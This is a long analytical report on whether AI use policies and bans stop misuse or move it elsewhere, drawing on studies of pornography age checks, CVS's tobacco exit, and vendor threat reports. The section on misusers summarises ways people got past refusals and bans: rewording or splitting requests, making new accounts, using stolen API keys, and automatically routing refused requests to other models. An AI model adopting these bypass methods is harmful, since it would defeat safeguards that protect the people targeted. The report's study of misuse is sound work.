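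This works only if buyers notice what is missing, and shoppers and experimental subjects often didn't. Certifiers may also prefer to leave some sellers out. In the model in *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022), a profit-maximising certifier chooses a design that certifies only some sellers and leaves buyers only partly informed. A regulator in the model who wanted transparency would choose a less precise certificate that more sellers would take up.

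A legal duty to disclose affects the worst sellers most, since they gain the most from silence. Mandatory labeling changed which salad dressings people bought, even though the best products already had labels. But the duty has to cover the right information. The EU's duty to disclose use policies is like requiring restaurants to display their cleaning rules. Enforcement figures or independent test results would be closer to a hygiene grade.

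Diners also avoid dirty kitchens because they might get ill themselves, whereas AI misuse mostly hurts people other than the vendor's customers. A grade for AI enforcement would therefore probably have less effect than the Los Angeles restaurant grades did, unless regulators, insurers or large public customers also acted on it.

### Applying Edelman's test to AI use policies

A published use policy would not help buyers identify careful vendors, since careless vendors publish them too. If ten careful vendors and ten careless ones all have a policy, a buyer who picks one of them at random still has only a 50% chance of getting a careful vendor.

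Buyers could learn more from a rarer practice, such as publishing yearly enforcement figures. Suppose eight of the careful vendors and three of the careless ones publish them. A vendor that publishes then has an 8 in 11 chance, or 73%, of being careful. But if vendors publish mainly to repair their reputations after a scandal, the publishers might instead be three careful vendors and six careless ones, and the chance would drop to 33%. Researchers could test outside audits or signatures on voluntary safety commitments in the same way, by comparing the companies that have them with those that don't.

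The hard part is finding an AI equivalent of SiteAdvisor, which could judge sites without relying on the sites or the certifiers. Testers would open ordinary accounts at every vendor, including those without a seal, and make the same harmful requests. They would record how many requests each model carried out and how long each account stayed open. Many vendors might object. OpenAI's policy, for example, forbids unsolicited safety testing, so the most careful vendors might also be the quickest to close the testers' accounts. The testers would have to count a quick closure in the vendor's favour.

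They would also need to account for each model's ability, much as Edelman accounted for the complexity of websites. A model too weak to write working malware would look safe even if its vendor enforced no restrictions. Reports of real misuse would be a useful second measure, but only alongside figures for each vendor's total use. Otherwise the largest vendors would look worst because they have the most customers.

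The small number of AI vendors would also make a similar comparison harder. Edelman's study covered half a million websites, while the fullest survey of AI use policies covered 30 developers. Suppose 15 of 30 vendors had a seal, and three of those were careless compared with nine of the other 15. If the seal were unrelated to carelessness, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the result would narrowly miss the usual standard for statistical significance.

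Open-weight models provide more cases to compare. McDuff and colleagues counted roughly 79,000 models on Hugging Face that have licences with use restrictions and about 400,000 that have standard open-source licences. Researchers could sample both groups and compare how often the models refuse harmful requests. However, the models aren't all independent cases. People who modify a model often keep its original licence, so thousands of these licences may result from a single decision at a company such as Meta.

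Vendors could run a version of the test on their own verified access programmes by comparing the rates of confirmed misuse among verified and ordinary accounts. This would give some evidence of whether the checks admit honest applicants more often than misusers, as they must to work as a seal. Vendors would have to adjust for the fact that verified users can do more with the model and may be monitored more closely. OpenAI and Anthropic should have most of the data they need, and they could publish the two rates without revealing how they detect misuse.

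## How much demand moves when one seller stops serving it

A seal or grade could help buyers find careful AI vendors, but misusers could still go to careless ones. AI vendors can't see how many do. Researchers have come much closer to counting customers who switch sellers in two other markets, online pornography and cigarettes, where some sellers stopped serving customers and others carried on. Most demand in these markets is lawful, so the studies measure how customers move rather than how much harm they do.

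### Adult websites under age-verification laws

Since 2023, 25 US states have passed laws that require pornography sites to check that visitors are at least 18, for example by asking for a government ID. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking all visitors from most of these states. The next two largest, XVideos and XNXX, didn't comply and relied on the laws being hard to enforce against them.

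Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, tracked what people did after the block, using browsing records from about 555,000 computers and phones whose owners had let the research company Comscore monitor them between 2022 and 2024. Many visitors got round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a device appear to be somewhere else. Most traffic data would place a Texan with a VPN in another state or country. Comscore still counts them as a Texan because it takes a device's location from its owner's details, not from its internet address.

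The researchers studied 15 states, from 16 weeks before Pornhub's block to eight weeks after it. They calculated how browsing changed in each state and subtracted the change over the same weeks in states that Pornhub hadn't blocked. This removes the effects of nationwide events, such as holidays. The method assumes that browsing in both groups of states would have followed the same trend without the blocks, as it roughly had beforehand.

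| What happened to every 100 hours at the top 25 adult sites | Hours |
|---|---|
| Were already at sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| Continued at restricted sites, mostly through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones | 10 |
| Ended | 10 |

Time on Pornhub itself fell by 54%, so anyone who looked only at Pornhub's figures would have greatly overestimated the effect on total viewing.

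Brown and colleagues couldn't observe VPN use directly, so they inferred it from the time people in blocked states still spent on restricted sites. Some of those people may only have been reading Pornhub's notice about the block, but such visits should have become rarer as the news spread, and the remaining time didn't shrink accordingly.

It is also uncertain whether all 10 hours ended. Some may have moved to social media. Time on TikTok and Reddit appeared to rise, but these estimates are imprecise and together account for less than half of the missing time. Comscore also can't track private browsing windows, but private browsing doesn't get around a block, so people had no new reason to start using it.

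Total viewing fell further in the second month than in the first, so people weren't yet returning. Eight weeks may still be too short a period to judge by. The Phoenix Center, a policy research organisation, found that searches for VPNs stayed high for about 20 weeks, which suggests people were still finding ways round the blocks after the study's eight weeks.

### What the result means for the formula

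These figures fit the net-reduction formula, *m* × *b* × (1 − *s* × *h*), if we use hours of viewing to measure harm. People had spent 50 of the 100 hours at sites that later restricted access, so *m* is 50. The restrictions removed 20 of those hours, so *b* is 0.4. Half of the 20 moved to other sites, so *s* is 0.5. If an hour does the same harm at any site, *h* is 1, and the net reduction is 50 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 10 hours.

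People who use a VPN to get around a block lower *b* rather than raise *s*, because they are still using the site that tried to block them. The AI equivalent is a banned user who comes back through a new account.

Better enforcement might not have helped much. If VPNs had stopped working and VPN users had behaved like the people who left, half of their 30 hours would have ended and the net reduction would have risen to 25. But people who set up a VPN are probably more determined than people who give up. If all 30 hours had moved to unrestricted sites instead, *b* would have risen to 1 and *s* to 0.8, and the net reduction would still have been 10. Stricter enforcement can therefore increase displacement, because the last people it stops may be the most willing to switch.

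The result also depends on *h*. If the unrestricted sites were less careful about what they hosted, an hour there could be worse than an hour on Pornhub, but it would have to be twice as bad to cancel the whole reduction.

A law prompted these restrictions, whereas AI use policies are voluntary. Several large sites restricted access at about the same time. Pornhub had about 30% of the time spent at the top 25 sites, and other sites that complied had another 21%. If Pornhub had acted alone, its visitors could also have moved to those other sites, so displacement would probably have been higher. But sites with about half of the viewing time ignored the law, so the outcome was much like that of a voluntary code that half the industry adopts.

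Blocking a whole state is also less targeted than most AI restrictions. Pornhub turned away all its visitors there, including adults the laws weren't meant to keep out, while an AI vendor usually refuses particular requests and keeps serving the customer.

Brown and colleagues had no data on minors, the group the laws were meant to protect, and the indirect evidence conflicts. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they continued more of it through VPNs, which suggests that teenagers would also get around the laws. But viewing on home computers fell more in households with children than in those without. Total viewing fell by 15% or less in every group the researchers examined.

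### Why search figures can't settle the question

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, studied the same laws using Google searches. They compared states that passed a law to a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble them, called a synthetic control. Three months after a law passed, searches for the main site that complied were 51% lower than in the control. Searches for the main site that didn't comply were 48.1% higher, and those for VPNs were 23.6% higher.

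The 51% fall in searches for the first site and the 48.1% rise for the second have different bases, so their similar size doesn't mean that nearly everyone switched. If people had made 100 searches for the first site and 40 for the second, the first would have lost 51 searches and the second would have gained about 19, so most of the lost searches would not have moved to the second site. If people had instead made 200 searches for the second site, it would have gained about 96, far more than the first site lost. Google's public figures show relative interest, not the number of searches, so they show the direction of a change better than its size.

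The increase in searches could also exaggerate the increase in viewing, because regular visitors can type a site's address or use a bookmark, while people looking for a replacement have to search for it. Google may also assign VPN users' searches to the wrong state.

In the browsing data, time on Pornhub fell by 54% and time on XVideos rose by about 33%. These percentages are of different starting totals, so they can't be compared directly. In minutes, XVideos gained only about 42% of what Pornhub lost, and some of that gain could have come from other restricted sites.

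Lang and colleagues conclude that the laws probably reduced total viewing while moving some of it to sites without age checks. The direction of both effects matches the browsing study, but their conclusion can't confirm that half of the lost hours moved.

### A site that removed most of its videos

Pornhub had made a different change in December 2020, without any law requiring it. After a New York Times article alleged that the site hosted videos of people who hadn't consented, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for its owner, MindGeek (now Aylo). Pornhub removed all videos from unverified uploaders, which cut its library from 13.8 million videos to 2.9 million within a week, while its two main rivals kept almost all of theirs.

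Pornhub's restriction is closer to an AI use policy than a state-wide block is, because the site stayed open and withheld only one kind of material. But the restriction wasn't entirely voluntary, because card companies had put pressure on Pornhub.

*Asymmetric Content Moderation in Search Markets* (Madio, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) uses daily traffic figures to track where visits went. Traffic to the site fell by 41% within a month. Over six months, visits to mainstream rivals rose by 10% and visits to "fringe" sites rose by 55%. These fringe sites are small, mostly host pirated videos and are often malicious, so *h* may well be above 1 for the visits that moved there.

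How much of the lost traffic moved is less clear. In slides from January 2025, Madio and colleagues estimated that MindGeek's sites lost 25 to 28 million visits a day, while fringe sites eventually gained 6 to 7 million and mainstream rivals gained 27 to 43 million. The combined gains were therefore larger than MindGeek's loss. The later paper reports a 10% rise for mainstream rivals, which would equal 27 million visits only if they had started with 270 million a day, roughly four times MindGeek's traffic. This makes the two versions' estimates hard to reconcile. Total visits can also rise when people move, since someone looking for a removed video may try several sites before finding it. The safest reading is that much of the traffic moved, possibly nearly all of it.

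MindGeek lost its visitors almost at once, but its competitors gained only 1% to 2% a week. A study that ended after a month would have missed most of the displacement. This is another reason to suspect that the eight-week study of age-verification laws underestimates how much viewing eventually moved.

Search engines and aggregators (sites that list videos from many other sites) sent more visitors to Pornhub's rivals after the removal, so people didn't need to know about those sites already. Pornhub responded by filing more copyright complaints to get infringing videos on rival sites removed from search results. A seller that restricts itself has a commercial reason to make its permissive competitors harder to find, which could reduce displacement a little.

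Where customers go also matters for oversight. The EU later placed XNXX under its rules for very large platforms, which Madio and colleagues attribute to the traffic it gained. Regulators may notice a large rival that absorbs displaced customers, but dozens of small sites can more easily escape their attention.

### A pharmacy chain that stopped selling cigarettes

CVS, one of the largest American pharmacy chains, voluntarily stopped selling tobacco in all its stores in September 2014. Smokers could still buy the same cigarettes at petrol stations, supermarkets and other pharmacies. If customers always switched to another seller when they could, the decision would have had no effect on smoking.

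*Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)* (Polinski, Howell and colleagues, 2017) examined purchases by 8,952 households that regularly scanned their shopping for a research firm. Households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38% more likely than those that had never bought them there to stop buying cigarettes for at least six months. CVS funded the study and employed all its authors at the time.

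The 38% estimate is uncertain because only 185 households had bought cigarettes exclusively at CVS, and the plausible range for the effect runs from 6% to 81%. These households typically bought only four packs in three months. The 453 households that had used both CVS and other shops typically bought 26 packs, and they were no more likely to stop buying cigarettes than those that had never bought them at CVS.

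Those 453 households also mattered more to CVS's sales. Multiplying the number of households by their average purchases suggests that the CVS-only group bought roughly a quarter of the panel's CVS packs, and that people who already had another place to buy them bought the rest.

Heavier smokers may have responded too. Among households that had bought at least three packs in the three months before the change, those that relied on CVS were more than twice as likely to stop. But this is weak evidence, because there were only 88 such households, 27 of which stopped.

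Polinski and colleagues also compared 13 states where CVS had a large market share with three states where it had no stores. They estimated that cigarette sales in the 13 states were about 1% lower over the next eight months than they would otherwise have been. This seems high, because all American pharmacies together sold only about 4.5% of the country's cigarettes in 2009 (figures cited in *Cigarettes smoked among daily and non-daily smokers*, Phillips, Ahern and colleagues, 2022). A 1% fall would mean that a large part of CVS's former sales had disappeared, even though most of those sales had probably been to people who had another supplier. CVS ran a prominent anti-smoking campaign at the same time, which might explain some of the difference, and three states are a small comparison group.

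Independent studies found smaller or narrower effects. Ali, Neff and colleagues (2020), in *Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior*, used a national telephone survey to compare smokers in counties with many CVS stores and smokers in counties with none. Over two years, the rate of attempts to quit rose by 2.21% in the first group relative to the second. The effect was larger in cities and not significant in rural areas. Attempts to quit often fail, and the researchers found no change in how many smokers smoked daily rather than occasionally.

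Phillips and colleagues found that occasional smokers in the cities where CVS had its largest market share smoked about 29% fewer cigarettes on the days they smoked than those in cities without a CVS. Daily smokers' consumption didn't change significantly. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis for Rite Aid, which kept selling tobacco, and found no effect.

They suggest that occasional smokers buy more on impulse. Someone who goes in for shampoo and sees cigarettes behind the till may buy a pack they would never have made a special trip for. If that shop stops selling them, a daily smoker will go to the next one.

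The people who responded smoked little to begin with. Occasional smokers made up 22% of the smokers in the survey and averaged four cigarettes on a smoking day, compared with 14 for daily smokers. Even if they had smoked four cigarettes every day, they would have accounted for less than 8% of the cigarettes smoked by the two groups.

Marketing researchers Ali Goli and Pradeep Chintagunta were more sceptical. They studied places where some or all pharmacies had stopped selling tobacco and found little evidence that this changed smokers' overall behaviour, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Should Drug Stores Be in the Tobacco Business?*. INFORMS's *Banning Unhealthy Products in Plea for Public Health Has Financial Downfalls* (2021) reports that sales of other products fell by about 4%, whether the pharmacies dropped tobacco by choice or because the law required it. Some smokers evidently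 moved their other shopping elsewhere too. An AI vendor could similarly lose business if a refusal leads a customer to move all their work to a competitor.

Even when a ban covers every shop in an area, customers can buy elsewhere. *Making a Smooth Exit?* (Goli, Mummalaneni and Chintagunta, 2023) studied how Massachusetts's June 2020 ban on menthol cigarettes affected sales in the state. Many residents kept smoking menthols and bought them in other states. Simha Mummalaneni estimated that the ban had "only been about 50 percent successful" (quoted in Chicago Booth's *Why Banning Menthol Cigarettes Locally Doesn't Work*). Downloading an AI model from another country takes less effort than driving to another state for cigarettes.

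### Which kinds of AI misuse would move

In the cigarette studies, habit most clearly predicts whether buyers switch to another seller. Professional scammers resemble daily smokers because they need a supplier every working day and lose income without one, so most will probably switch. Someone who angrily asks a chatbot to write a threatening message to an ex-partner is more like the shopper who buys cigarettes on impulse after noticing them at the till. If the chatbot refuses, the anger may pass before they find another chatbot.

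A customer who already has a second supplier can switch with almost no effort. Households that bought cigarettes both at CVS and elsewhere kept buying them after CVS stopped selling them. Many people now use more than one AI model, and a misuser among them who is refused by one can easily try another. A first refusal is more likely to stop someone who has only used one chatbot and doesn't know which others would help.

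Misusers who don't know of other suppliers may eventually learn of them. Pornhub's former visitors found alternatives through search engines and aggregators, and online forums could help misusers by listing models that rarely refuse. The number of permissive models matters less than how easily an ordinary person can find one that works. Misuse could fall in the first weeks after a restriction and then rise again as the information spreads, so a vendor that measures the effect too early would overestimate it.

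Determination matters most for the rarest and most serious misuse. Someone planning a biological attack would put up with far more inconvenience than a person looking for a video, so a restriction would probably stop them only if no other supplier's model were good enough. The cigarette and pornography studies can't show how often that happens, because a packet of cigarettes is the same in every shop and most adult sites offer much the same thing, while AI models differ far more. The evidence from these markets is probably a fair guide to what scammers would do, since they can use almost any model, but it probably overstates how much misuse would move when an attacker needs the best model available.

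## What AI misusers do when a vendor refuses or bans them

AI vendors' investigators track organised misusers, such as propaganda firms, scam centres and state agencies, and report what some of them did after a refusal or a ban. These reports rarely cover casual misusers. The best evidence on casual misuse comes from outside researchers who counted the sexualised images people made with Grok in early 2026, when it had few limits. Other researchers tracked image models after Civitai, a site for sharing them, tightened its rules.

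### Asking again or opening a new account

The easiest response to a refusal is to ask again. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several operations, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which the misuser reworded a request or broke it into harmless-looking parts. For example, Claude at first refused to help a user linked to Chinese police with a report on suppressing unrest, but the user rephrased the request and got advice on controlling ten named citizens. Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, who had more success with small pieces of the same work. Counting every refusal as stopped misuse would therefore overestimate *b*, the share of misuse that the vendor's policy stops.

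After a ban, many misusers open another account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that scam centres very often try to restart after a disruption and change some of their behaviour, probably to avoid detection. OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including a Russian propaganda operation it calls Stop News, which came back to ChatGPT after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024. Stop News still used ChatGPT for articles and scripts but made far fewer images with it. It also asked ChatGPT to describe scenes for other companies' video tools, though OpenAI couldn't tell which tools.

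Stop News thus returned to the vendor that had banned it for text, which lowers *b*, and went to other suppliers for video, which may raise *s*, the share of stopped misuse that continues elsewhere. (The videos may have been a new venture rather than a replacement for the images.)

Well-funded groups can prepare for bans. Anthropic found that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had set up two large pools of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned the first pool, of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second. A criminal group with enough money could do the same.

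Other misusers steal access, and identity checks do little against this. One hacktivist campaign against European political parties ran for a month on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Such keys are credentials that let software use a paid account. Criminals who broke into other companies found AI keys there and switched to using them for their own work.

### Using several suppliers at once

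A refusal may not stop a misuser who has another way to do the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an example. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user also described teams with hundreds of staff and their own copies of open-weight models, including DeepSeek's.

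The campaign attracted almost no attention. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit views, and the user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. This lack of attention can't be credited to ChatGPT's refusal, because most of the propaganda that Anthropic found people making with Claude also drew little or no real engagement. By removing the accounts, the platforms may have prevented more harm than the refusal did.

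Some groups use different companies' models for different tasks. Anthropic describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three in four profiles were AI personas posing as people. At least 25,000 people talked to the personas in two weeks. Claude wrote the personas' messages, another company's model suggested replies for paid human workers, and a third model edited profile pictures. A group like this still has accounts with other vendors after one bans it, but it would have to find out whether another model could do the banned model's job.

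The developer of a platform for virologists automated the switch with a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. The platform's customers worked in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and some had links to military institutions. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator was back within days. The developer then changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude.

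The restriction therefore moved the forbidden requests elsewhere, but Anthropic kept the customer. Some of these requests concerned research that could make a virus more dangerous but could also help people develop vaccines. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, so it is unclear how many of the requests that moved were misuse.

Some misusers choose a restrictive supplier even when a more permissive one is available. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used VPNs to reach ChatGPT and risked a ban, even though they could have used Chinese models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI couldn't tell why. The groups may have thought ChatGPT wrote better English, or they may have been used to it.

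### When the next vendor is also watching

Misusers who move to another large vendor may lose their accounts there too. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an influence operation that it called A2Z. The following year Anthropic banned a customer who was running over a hundred fake social media accounts to promote clients' political views. OpenAI read Anthropic's description of the case and linked the customer to A2Z. OpenAI's ban may not have caused the group to start using Anthropic's models, since it could have been using both companies' models all along.

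In a later case, OpenAI noticed that a group it had banned was active again and warned Anthropic. Anthropic used the tip to find a Kenyan account that was producing political posts in batches of 50, written to look like the views of ordinary citizens. Anthropic removed the account before the posts reached any real audience.

Co-operation like this lowers *s*, because the second vendor also stops misuse that has moved to it. But it may also make downloaded models more attractive to a group that expects every large vendor to recognise it.

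### Settling for a weaker model

Restrictions can also reduce harm by limiting misusers to less capable models. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered that a researcher in a country it doesn't serve had spent weeks planning risky bird flu experiments with Claude. Filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of the weakest. Anthropic estimates that these two models gave mostly clerical help, far less than a stronger model would have. If so, *h*, the relative harm of displaced misuse, was well below 1. But Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, and outsiders can't check the conversations.

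The Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable, but safeguards spoiled the results and it eventually gave up. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because they judged that both had weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards thus moved most of the work to a competitor's model that may have been nearly as useful, while Claude mainly graded the answers.

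Bans can also come too late to stop the misuse. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write much of the software for a state surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on a local model and continues to operate. A ban has more effect on misuse that needs a steady supply of new output, such as a scam run through thousands of AI-written conversations, than on misuse that relies on software built once.

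### The misusers a vendor can't see

The misusers a vendor can describe after a ban are mostly those who stayed or returned. The vendor usually can't see the ones who moved to another supplier or gave up, so these cases are weak evidence that bans rarely work.

Suppose a vendor bans 100 equally harmful groups and 20 of them return. If 40 of the other 80 move to another supplier and the rest give up, *s*, the share of those 80 that move, is 0.5. If only eight move, *s* is 0.1. The vendor sees 20 groups return in both cases, so it can't tell from that number how much misuse it displaced.

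The 20 groups may also be unusual. A group appears in a report twice only if it is persistent enough to come back and careless enough for investigators to recognise it. A more skilful group might return unnoticed, and the vendor would wrongly count it as gone. Someone who read the policy and never tried to misuse the model wouldn't appear at all.

Vendors also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. Apart from one attempt to copy a model, none involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models. Anthropic believes that strong safeguards kept misusers on older models, and that may be right. But Fable had been on sale for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and the report wouldn't include misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

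Investigators occasionally learn what misusers do outside a vendor's service. OpenAI found out that the campaign against Takaichi had continued, but only because the user kept the account and came back to it. If OpenAI had closed the account at the first refusal, the case might have looked like a success. The Philippine news site Philstar found that some X accounts run by a Chinese operation were still posting after OpenAI had banned the operation from ChatGPT. The operators could have been using another model or writing the posts themselves.

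Vendors could compare lists of banned customers to see how many reappear at a competitor. That would give a minimum for *s*, because it would miss anyone who switched to a downloaded model or signed up under an unrecognised new identity.

### What people did when Grok had few limits

Grok has an account on the social network X, where it alters photos at users' request and posts the results publicly. In late December 2025, people began asking it to undress women and children in photos, often ones the victims had posted themselves. On December 31, Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, shared an image it had made of him in a bikini, and requests rose sharply.

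ChatGPT refused similar requests, so the episode gives some idea of how much misuse appears when a large vendor doesn't block it. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days from December 31, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked some by hand. They also cite the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which used a broader definition and a random sample of 20,000 images.

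The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* reports a separate count by Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people). AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports how the mix of images changed after X added limits.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million (41% of images) |
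| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | Just over 3 million (65%) |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours, January 5 to 6 | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal clothing | About half of images |
| AI Forensics | January 13 to 14 | People in minimal clothing | Below 10% |

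The estimates use different definitions but are fairly similar in scale. For example, 1.8 million images in nine days is about 8,300 an hour, close to Oh's hourly rate for a single day.

Oh also found that the other top five websites for this material averaged 79 new images an hour. If that is the average for each site, the five together made about 395 an hour, or 6% as many as Grok. Even if all their users had switched to Grok, they would have accounted for only a small part of its output. Smaller sites and private apps may have supplied more, but most people making these images on X had probably not been making them elsewhere at close to that rate.

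There was evidently a lot of latent demand from people who would misuse AI if it were easy enough but hadn't bothered to seek out a way. Grok was free, the victim's photo was often already on X, and the result appeared in front of an audience. A user of an undressing site has to find the site, upload a photo and post the result somewhere. These steps take only minutes, but they seem to have put off a great many people.

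Publicity, as well as convenience, explains part of the fourteenfold rise in images. The nine-day comparison starts from Musk's post, not from a change in Grok's rules, and AI Forensics had already found in the last week of December that about half of the images showed people in minimal clothing. Some users were probably joining a craze that would have faded without any new limits.

The figures also count images, not people or harm. A few thousand users could have made a large share of the images. Many showed women in bikinis, which is less explicit than what specialised sites offer, but Grok posted them publicly, sometimes in reply to the woman herself. A public image that a woman's friends and employer can see may hurt her more than several that a stranger keeps private.

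### After X added limits

On January 8, X restricted Grok's image-making to users who paid for certain features, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week, X said that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10%. Since the total number of images had also fallen, the number showing people in minimal clothing must have fallen by an even larger proportion.

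The limits covered only Grok's account on X. Conger and colleagues report that people could still make sexual images privately with Grok's own app and website. AI Forensics found that these produced far more explicit material than the X account had, including full nudity and sexual acts. Some users may have moved from one of the company's products to another, but none of these counts covers private use, so we can't calculate *s*.

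By June 2026, the magazine WIRED had found dozens of explicit images and videos of real women on public Grok pages, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. xAI removed them after WIRED asked about them. When WIRED tried similar prompts on other companies' models, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI blocked them, while Google's Gemini rejected one and carried out another.

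Researchers told WIRED that the new filters seemed to have reduced undressing images of real people, and fewer had appeared on X in recent months. But Canada's privacy commissioner found that the company had not shown that its safeguards worked. Users on Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about stricter moderation. Their complaints suggest that at least some of them hadn't found a substitute they liked as much, since people who had would have had less reason to complain.

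Tightening the rules may not fully undo the effect of having had few limits. Before January, many Grok users may never have thought of using AI to undress someone. Afterwards they knew it was possible, and some may have looked for another tool. The limits probably ended much of the casual misuse on X, while a more determined minority moved to private tools, but nobody has measured the size of that minority.

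### Image models that survived a ban

Researchers have measured movement more directly at Civitai, because they could count the files that moved. Civitai is a site for sharing models that users have adapted to draw a particular style, subject or person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) pointed out that Civitai's policy, unlike that of the larger model-sharing site Hugging Face, didn't explicitly ban models of identifiable people made without their consent.

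In May 2025 Civitai banned all models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save copies and put more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

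The models had moved to Hugging Face, which had stricter written rules. It already prohibited sexual material made without the consent of the people shown. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) explains that the site relied on reports and moderation to enforce this rule across a vast number of files. In practice, it was the more permissive supplier for these models until someone reported them.

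The same study gives a rough idea of how many models moved. Of the 221,304 models and other files it surveyed on Civitai, 33,804 imitated real people. The 5,000 on Hugging Face equal about 15% of that number. The real share could be higher, since people may have saved other models privately or posted them elsewhere. The survey also may not match exactly what was on Civitai when the ban took effect.

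*s* depends on how much harm people do with the models, so even an exact share of models saved wouldn't measure it. If the archivists saved the most popular models, 15% of the files could account for most of the use. But former Civitai users might not know that the copies exist. To measure displacement properly, researchers would need to compare how often people downloaded and used each model before and after the ban.

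Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, looked at eight model-sharing sites and found 23,947 image models that developers advertised for uses forbidden or restricted by at least one major site. Many of these models appeared on CivArchive on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai tightened an earlier part of its policy. CivArchive, which publishes no content rules, lists models from other sites and links to the files. About 12% of the models in the study were still available there after their original sites had banned them.

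That 12% is a share of the models that Wang and colleagues could find. They couldn't count banned models that had disappeared everywhere, so the figure doesn't show how often a ban succeeds. AI vendors face the same selection problem with banned customers. About 41% of the models in the study had copies on more than one site, but the sites themselves did much of the copying, so the 12% also isn't evidence that many users moved from one site to another.

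Most of what Wang and colleagues counted was also not clearly misuse. About three-quarters of the models were for sexual or nude images, which are often legal, and only 935 were advertised as producing the likeness of a real person. Legal images of imaginary adults are better described as a disputed use than as misuse.

CivArchive's links to models of real people stop working if the sites storing the files delete them, so a few large hosts could make many of these models much harder to get. They would have to delete the files before people saved their own copies, and Civitai's notice period gave its users time to save them.

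Even when copies survive, someone who once typed a short request to Grok would have to find the right file, download it and learn to run it. Many of the people who made images on X in January would probably not do that.

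## How far behind the permissive alternatives are

A misuser who downloads a model can do only as much harm as that model allows. A customer's outside option is their best alternative when a vendor refuses them, and its quality largely determines *h*, the relative harm of displaced misuse. If the alternative isn't capable enough for the misuse, *h* is zero, however many people switch.

Permissive models keep improving, so a misuse that is too hard for them today may not be next year. The capability lag is the time permissive models take to match the best restricted models. Researchers have mostly measured it for open-weight models.

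### General ability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the leading closed models on average. It compared models using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it found the most recent date when the leading closed model wasn't significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, and counted the time since then as the lag.

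This test is lenient because an open model can count as having caught up while still scoring somewhat lower. When Epoch required a higher score, the average gap rose to six months. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more for the public ones, so the true gap may be larger.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a similar lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. With that lag, the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models can. But Mozilla found that both kinds could handle tasks of under eight hours, so someone misusing a model for short tasks may lose nothing by switching to an open one.

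The lag grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Misusers can download a model from any country, so Kimi's shorter lag matters more here.

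Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

### Hacking

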